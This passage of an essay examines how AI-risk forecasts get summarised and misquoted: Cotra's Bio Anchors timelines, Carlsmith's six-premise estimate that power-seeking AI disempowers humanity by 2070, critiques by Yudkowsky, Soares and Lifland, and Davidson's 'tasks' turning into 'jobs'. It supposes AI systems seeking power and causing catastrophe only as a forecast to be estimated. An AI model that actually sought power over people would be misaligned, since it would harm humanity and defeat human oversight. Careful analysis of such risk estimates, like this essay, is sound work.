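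Later texts reported these revisions inconsistently. One student summary of Carlsmith's report gives both his original figure and the higher one from a year later. The October 2023 summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, based mainly on the abridged paper, gives only the new one. A footnote in that summary cites Cotra's 2020 report for the claim that transformative AI is more likely than not by 2065. Like Karnofsky's 2055, this is consistent with her estimates, but it is 15 years later than the report's median and 25 years later than the median she had held for over a year. The same footnote quotes two forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus and updates both to September 2023. Metaculus displays its current forecasts, but someone reading Cotra's 2020 report would not learn from it that she had revised her estimate in a later post.

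### Summaries of summaries

Alexander acknowledged in 2022 that he had used Karnofsky's summary and a digest by Rohin Shah, who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*. He clearly also used Cotra's own material, since he took readers through her spreadsheet and did not repeat Karnofsky's figure of 2055. The safe way to build on someone else's summary is to borrow its explanation but take the numbers from the original.

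In Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, the entry for Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) has an abstract, labelled "AI-generated", that omits the number and describes the probability of catastrophe as "currently low" but high enough to cause serious concern. Giving Carlsmith's estimate of 5% would have been shorter and more accurate. The estimate covered the whole period to 2070, so "currently" changes its meaning, and whether 5% is low depends on what is at stake.

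The entry for the fourth part of Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is even less accurate. Its abstract attributes to her the idea that the energy an organism can consume limits its lifetime computation. She did not use this method. Yudkowsky had offered energy use as an absurd alternative, asking whether the brain's 20 watts implied that an AI would also need about 20 watts. Somebody who read only the abstract would mistake something close to his parody for the content of her report.

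### Which version people cite

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, classes Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports as "policy reports", separate from scholarly books and academic papers. Yet he takes the wording of the argument he criticises from the abridged version of Carlsmith's report, which he dates to 2025, and refers to the 2021 original for a slightly fuller statement. A compact list of premises in a published book is easier to quote than a long draft. Thorstad is not a typical reader, however, because he was one of the three editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, the collection for which Carlsmith prepared the abridgement.

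Thorstad gave each premise a name and dropped the condition that the earlier premises hold, and he noted both changes in a footnote. Dropping the condition doesn't matter in a paper about whether the premises are true, but it would matter to anyone who attached Carlsmith's probabilities to Thorstad's list, because those probabilities are conditional.

The estimate people see also depends on which version is cited. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum announcement, gives no estimate. Carlsmith posted the preprint on arXiv more than a year after the report came out, and its abstract, which he could amend, gives both the old and new estimates. In August 2022, Cotra's report was still in a Google Drive folder and not on arXiv, and her new median was in a separate post.

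Researchers on LessWrong argued that month that more alignment work belonged on arXiv, where Google Scholar would find it and count its citations. One of them, who had prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies, recalled that these almost always left out anything outside Google Scholar and the publication archives. Submitting a document already laid out like a paper may take less than an hour, but one author logged 89 hours turning a blog post into a paper. arXiv also rejected some of the other researchers' submissions without explanation.

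In the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021) that December, Shah explained that he had put his own probabilities into Carlsmith's six premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, decided he had set the fourth premise too low, and ended at about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and thought the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. He also told readers that Carlsmith's 5% was a lower bound, a qualification that is lost when the estimate is given only as "about 5%". Some dangerous scenarios violate one of the six premises, he wrote, and Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for them.

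The student summary used the same structure and arrived at 14%. It also repeatedly drew six probabilities at random between 10% and 90%, and their products averaged only 1% to 2%. This somewhat supports Nate Soares's objection, which Shah reported in the same issue, that splitting an argument into six steps tends to make the total too low. Shah's exercise is still the best use anyone made of a headline estimate in these cases, because it showed readers where he and Carlsmith disagreed. An author can encourage readers to do the same exercise by printing the premises with blanks for their own probabilities before giving any numbers.

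### Writing, dating and citing an estimate

An author should state the estimate in one full sentence and use that sentence in every version. It should include the event, the probability, the range the author finds plausible, whose judgement it is and the date. For Bio Anchors, it could have been "In July 2020, Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and considered medians from 2040 to 2090 plausible." A note can add that the model's output was 2053 and that she rounded it. The sentence after the estimate should name the input the author is least sure about and the one the author has researched least.

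When the estimate changes, the author should keep the old figure, with its date, and put the new one beside it in the abstract and at the top of every short version they can still edit. They should also explain whether the evidence or the definition changed, and which part of the calculation changed as a result. Recordings and printed chapters can't be amended, so the sentence that states the estimate should include its date.

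People who repeat an estimate should take it from the full report or the author's latest update, even if they found it in a summary, and cite the version they used. If they round it, they should start from the author's figure rather than someone else's rounded version. For example, if the author's median is 2050, "more likely than not by 2065" is true but a poor substitute.

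## Finding where a misreading began

Someone can copy an estimate correctly and still misunderstand it. When people argue about what an author claimed, comparing the disputed claim with the published texts often settles the matter. The first step is to write the claim as one sentence and look for it in the full report, including the definitions and footnotes. If it is there, the reader has not misread the report. If it isn't, the next step is to check the short versions that came out before the dispute. If one of them contains the claim, or has wording that naturally leads to it, whoever wrote that version probably introduced it. If none does, the reader introduced it. If both sides agree about what the author wrote but keep arguing, they have a real disagreement that better wording would not have prevented.

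The dates can rule out a summary as the source of a mistake, but they can't show that a particular reader used it. A dispute can also have several origins, as the one over Bio Anchors did.

### Whether Bio Anchors predicted a year

Karnofsky began his August 2021 summary by describing the technical reports behind his series as "focused almost entirely on forecasting one number", the year by which transformative AI would arrive. Further down, he gave probabilities for three dates and passed on Cotra's warning that her method was probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than 50 years away. Someone who remembered only the opening would have expected a single date instead of a set of probabilities.

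Karnofsky then wrote a follow-up for sceptics, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A climate model, he explained, tries to include every major influence on temperature and combine them into a best guess. Bio Anchors leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data or a breakthrough in how people design AI. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra had costed. For him, the method's use was to limit the range of views a sensible person could hold. His probabilities in 2021, with the ranges he could sympathise with, were:

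| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

The follow-up quotes the summary, so it came later. It came before Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, where Karnofsky called it "a recent piece". The follow-up does not mention Yudkowsky's critique of 1 December 2021, so it was probably not a response to that critique. Karnofsky added a link to the follow-up near the top of his summary but did not change the phrase about one number.

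Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote his critique as a dialogue with earlier forecasters and an imaginary Open Philanthropy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Yudkowsky argued that its arrival depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either would ruin the forecast. They can learn from the human brain how much computing power evolution needed, but evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's.

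Cotra did allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that researchers switch to different methods rather than just making the same one more efficient. He calculated that her rate implied AI methods had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. Somebody with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match any AI result of 2021, which he did not believe. He also didn't think that wide ranges and several alternative calculations helped, because combining many estimates of an irrelevant quantity still gives an irrelevant answer. He thought they did harm, because readers give more authority to a long, careful report full of alternatives.

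Yudkowsky also anticipated the defence that Bio Anchors gives a soft upper bound, a date by which AI should probably have arrived by some route. That defence holds only if the brute-force route would succeed, and he suspected that a human-sized version of the language model GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. His imaginary opponent then objected that if the method might not work at all, Yudkowsky could not also call its date predictably too late. Yudkowsky granted that there was "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He thought the estimate was very weak evidence about timing, and he had other reasons to expect AI sooner.

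Yudkowsky's main historical example may be a misreading. He wrote that the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. Commenters on the essay checked Moravec's 1988 book and found that 2010 was his date for the hardware, in a machine costing $10 million. Moravec expected machines to equal humans in about 40 years. Yudkowsky seems to have read a date for affordable computing as a date for AI, and a hasty reader might do the same with Cotra's.

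About half of Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* is quotation, because he wanted to avoid misrepresenting anyone, and he suggested that readers spot-check him. His chief complaint was that Yudkowsky made Cotra seem to assume that modern machine learning would produce transformative AI. In the passages Karnofsky quoted, she argued that her estimate could be useful even if AI came "through a very different path", because once one route is affordable, somebody may take it or a cheaper one. Her section on timelines explained that the model estimated the chance that some project could afford enough computing to train such a system with the methods of the day, and was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". She also gave the reasons for the warning that Karnofsky had passed on. Data or testing might still cause delays in a year like 2025, and by 2075 people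 would probably have found another way.

Karnofsky was right about that, but another passage he quoted supports the people who read Bio Anchors as a forecast. Cotra considered whether her results were conservative or aggressive, and decided to treat them as "a rough central estimate for when TAI [transformative AI] will be developed." So anyone who took 2050 as her best guess had read her correctly. Karnofsky's bounds are also a reasonable use of her work, and he believed she mostly agreed with him.

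The central estimate came from Cotra, and Karnofsky's opening made it sound like the whole purpose of the exercise. Yudkowsky introduced the assumption that deep learning had to be the route. He and Karnofsky did disagree about brute force. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not have worked, and Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would have.

The clarification does not seem to have changed how people cite the report. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay had already written that most people were "just looking at the default median conclusion". In 2025 Yudkowsky still cited Bio Anchors for its median of 2050, and in 2026 Astral Codex Ten still discussed its "headline prediction". Others in the 2025 argument replied that Cotra had never been confident AI would not arrive before 2040, but they cited her probabilities, not Karnofsky's post. Karnofsky might have done better to open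 his summary with "Cotra estimated when one very expensive way of training transformative AI would become affordable, and used that as a rough guide to when such AI would arrive."

### The 80% in Carlsmith's second premise

That 2025 argument took place on LessWrong, under the post *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. In the same comment, Yudkowsky attacked Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate because it assumed only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this was "false as stated" and quoted the premise and a footnote from the report.

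Where Carlsmith gave his probabilities, he wrote the premise as "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems | (1)." The vertical bar means "given", so the 80% applies only if the first premise is true, which is that building such systems is possible and affordable. APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware, a definition that excludes many AI agents. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what the system would gain by having power over people.

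Carlsmith also used "incentives" in an unusual way. In his example, if people will buy tables, and the only or most efficient tables anyone can make are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. Similarly, there can be strong incentives to build APS systems even if nobody particularly wants AI that understands power. The other 20% mostly covered the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful together. Companies might then do the same work with collections of specialised systems, in which case people would build a great deal of powerful AI, but not the kind Carlsmith was worried about.

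The full report therefore doesn't contain the claim that perhaps nobody would try. Neither does the abstract, where Carlsmith called the systems "relevantly powerful and agentic" and wrote that "there will be strong incentives to do so". The abstract gives no probability for any premise. Its wording might explain how "APS systems" became "agentic AI", but the rest of the mistake was Yudkowsky's. Carlsmith had thanked him for input on earlier stages of the project. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and explained that he had been posting from his phone.

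The commenters then argued over what "strong" meant, and here the fault was Carlsmith's. One suggested a threshold of more than a billion dollars a year in spending and offered to bet on it. The commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky had something much larger in mind and put the probability of the premise at 90%, then perhaps 95%. A third searched the report for a couple of minutes and found little to indicate what would count. Carlsmith had acknowledged that he had not worded his premises precisely enough for a prediction market.

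A fuller abstract could have prevented the main mistake by explaining the 20% as well as the 80%: "If such systems are possible, I give an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them. In the other 20% of cases, more specialised AI will probably do the work."

### Whether six premises make the total too low

Yudkowsky also called the estimate a case of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", the mistake of splitting a claim into so many uncertain steps that the product of their probabilities is bound to be small. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made this objection at length in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows Carlsmith's conditional probabilities from April 2021 and his running total, along with the probabilities of two critics, Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland. All are historical forecasts for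 the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running total | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 90% | 95% |
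| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | | 30% | 69% |

Soares argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to roughly 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three to roughly 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these totals. Soares also thought the later probabilities should become extreme, because if the first few premises of a long story come true, whatever made them true probably makes the rest likely too.

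He tested the effect on himself. His total was 77% with a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix and 69% with all six premises. That is some evidence for his objection, but eight points is small compared with the gap between 69% and Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith's estimates for the three premises, 65%, 35% and 20%, also multiply to about 5%, though he admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in six.

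Carlsmith also estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe, at about 95%. Soares replied that this did not help, because humanity escapes if any one of the premises fails, so a longer list only adds more ways to escape. He wanted an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. In his example, survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these, humanity's chance of survival would be 22.5%.

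Lifland had a related worry. He compared the problem to a board game, where players aim for a position from which they are likely to win. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity. Lifland thought they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Such a state is much harder to achieve, which might justify very high probabilities that people are reluctant to write down.

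Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do have many parts. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He said an argument should be divided where its real uncertainties are, and he thought that three premises, at least, could not be an artificial number. Soares's survival argument also had a weakness, since humanity might survive without all three conditions. But Carlsmith was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may well be one that loses control entirely. He told Lifland that aiming for a good final state would bring in human misuse of AI and other dangers outside the report's scope, but he agreed that it was important to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems.

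None of this is a misreading. Soares replaced APS systems with his own broader idea of which AI is dangerous, but he said so and warned that this might explain some of the disagreement. Carlsmith had discussed the bias in the full report, along with the opposite danger of leaving necessary steps unstated in a short argument. The six-premise format did not force a low answer either, since Lifland got 30% from it and Soares 69%. Most of their difference from Carlsmith comes from the third and fifth premises, and even careful readers can disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether the damage would spread to everyone.

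A better abstract could have shown readers how uncertain Carlsmith was about the number, though it could not have ended the argument. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the abstract, he calls his probabilities "rough" and "subjective" but gives neither range. He could have included one by writing "about 5%, though plausible inputs give anything from 0.1% to 40%".

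### Tasks and jobs

In a 2023 blog post about Davidson's takeoff report, Scott Alexander wrote that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing 100% of them. Davidson's starting point was AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He wrote "tasks" in both the forum post and the web edition, so the change to "jobs" was Alexander's.

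Suppose an economy has ten equally valuable jobs, each made up of five equally valuable tasks, and AI learns to do one task in every job. It can then do 20% of the tasks but none of the jobs. To do 20% of the jobs, it would have to learn all five tasks in two of them. AI will therefore probably reach Davidson's starting point well before Alexander's, while the end point, where AI can do everything, is much the same for both. Alexander kept Davidson's three years but applied them to a period that is probably shorter. Someone who started counting only when AI had taken over a fifth of all jobs could find that much of the three years had already passed.

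The substitution also affects how people judge the evidence. Alexander suggested that people of low intelligence can do perhaps 20% of jobs, so an AI as intelligent as they are might reach the threshold. But he saw a problem with this, because AI could already write coherent essays that many of them could not. This unevenness is easier to describe in terms of tasks, since an AI can be excellent at one part of a job and useless at another.

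Alexander kept some of Davidson's other distinctions. He explained that "can automate" meant being clever enough in theory, and that even a brilliant AI can't do plumbing until it has a robot body. This is looser than Davidson's "readily", which also sets conditions on profit and time. Later in the same essay, he shortened the forecast again, to AI going from "20% of the economy to 100%" in about three years. On its own, that sounds like a forecast of how much work AI actually does, which Davidson expected to grow far more slowly than how much it could do.

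"Jobs" is a more natural word than "tasks", so a writer who wants to be readable will use it unless the original gives a reason not to. Davidson could have given that reason next to the definition in his shortest version by adding, "20% of tasks could mean a fifth of the work in every job, with no job fully automated."
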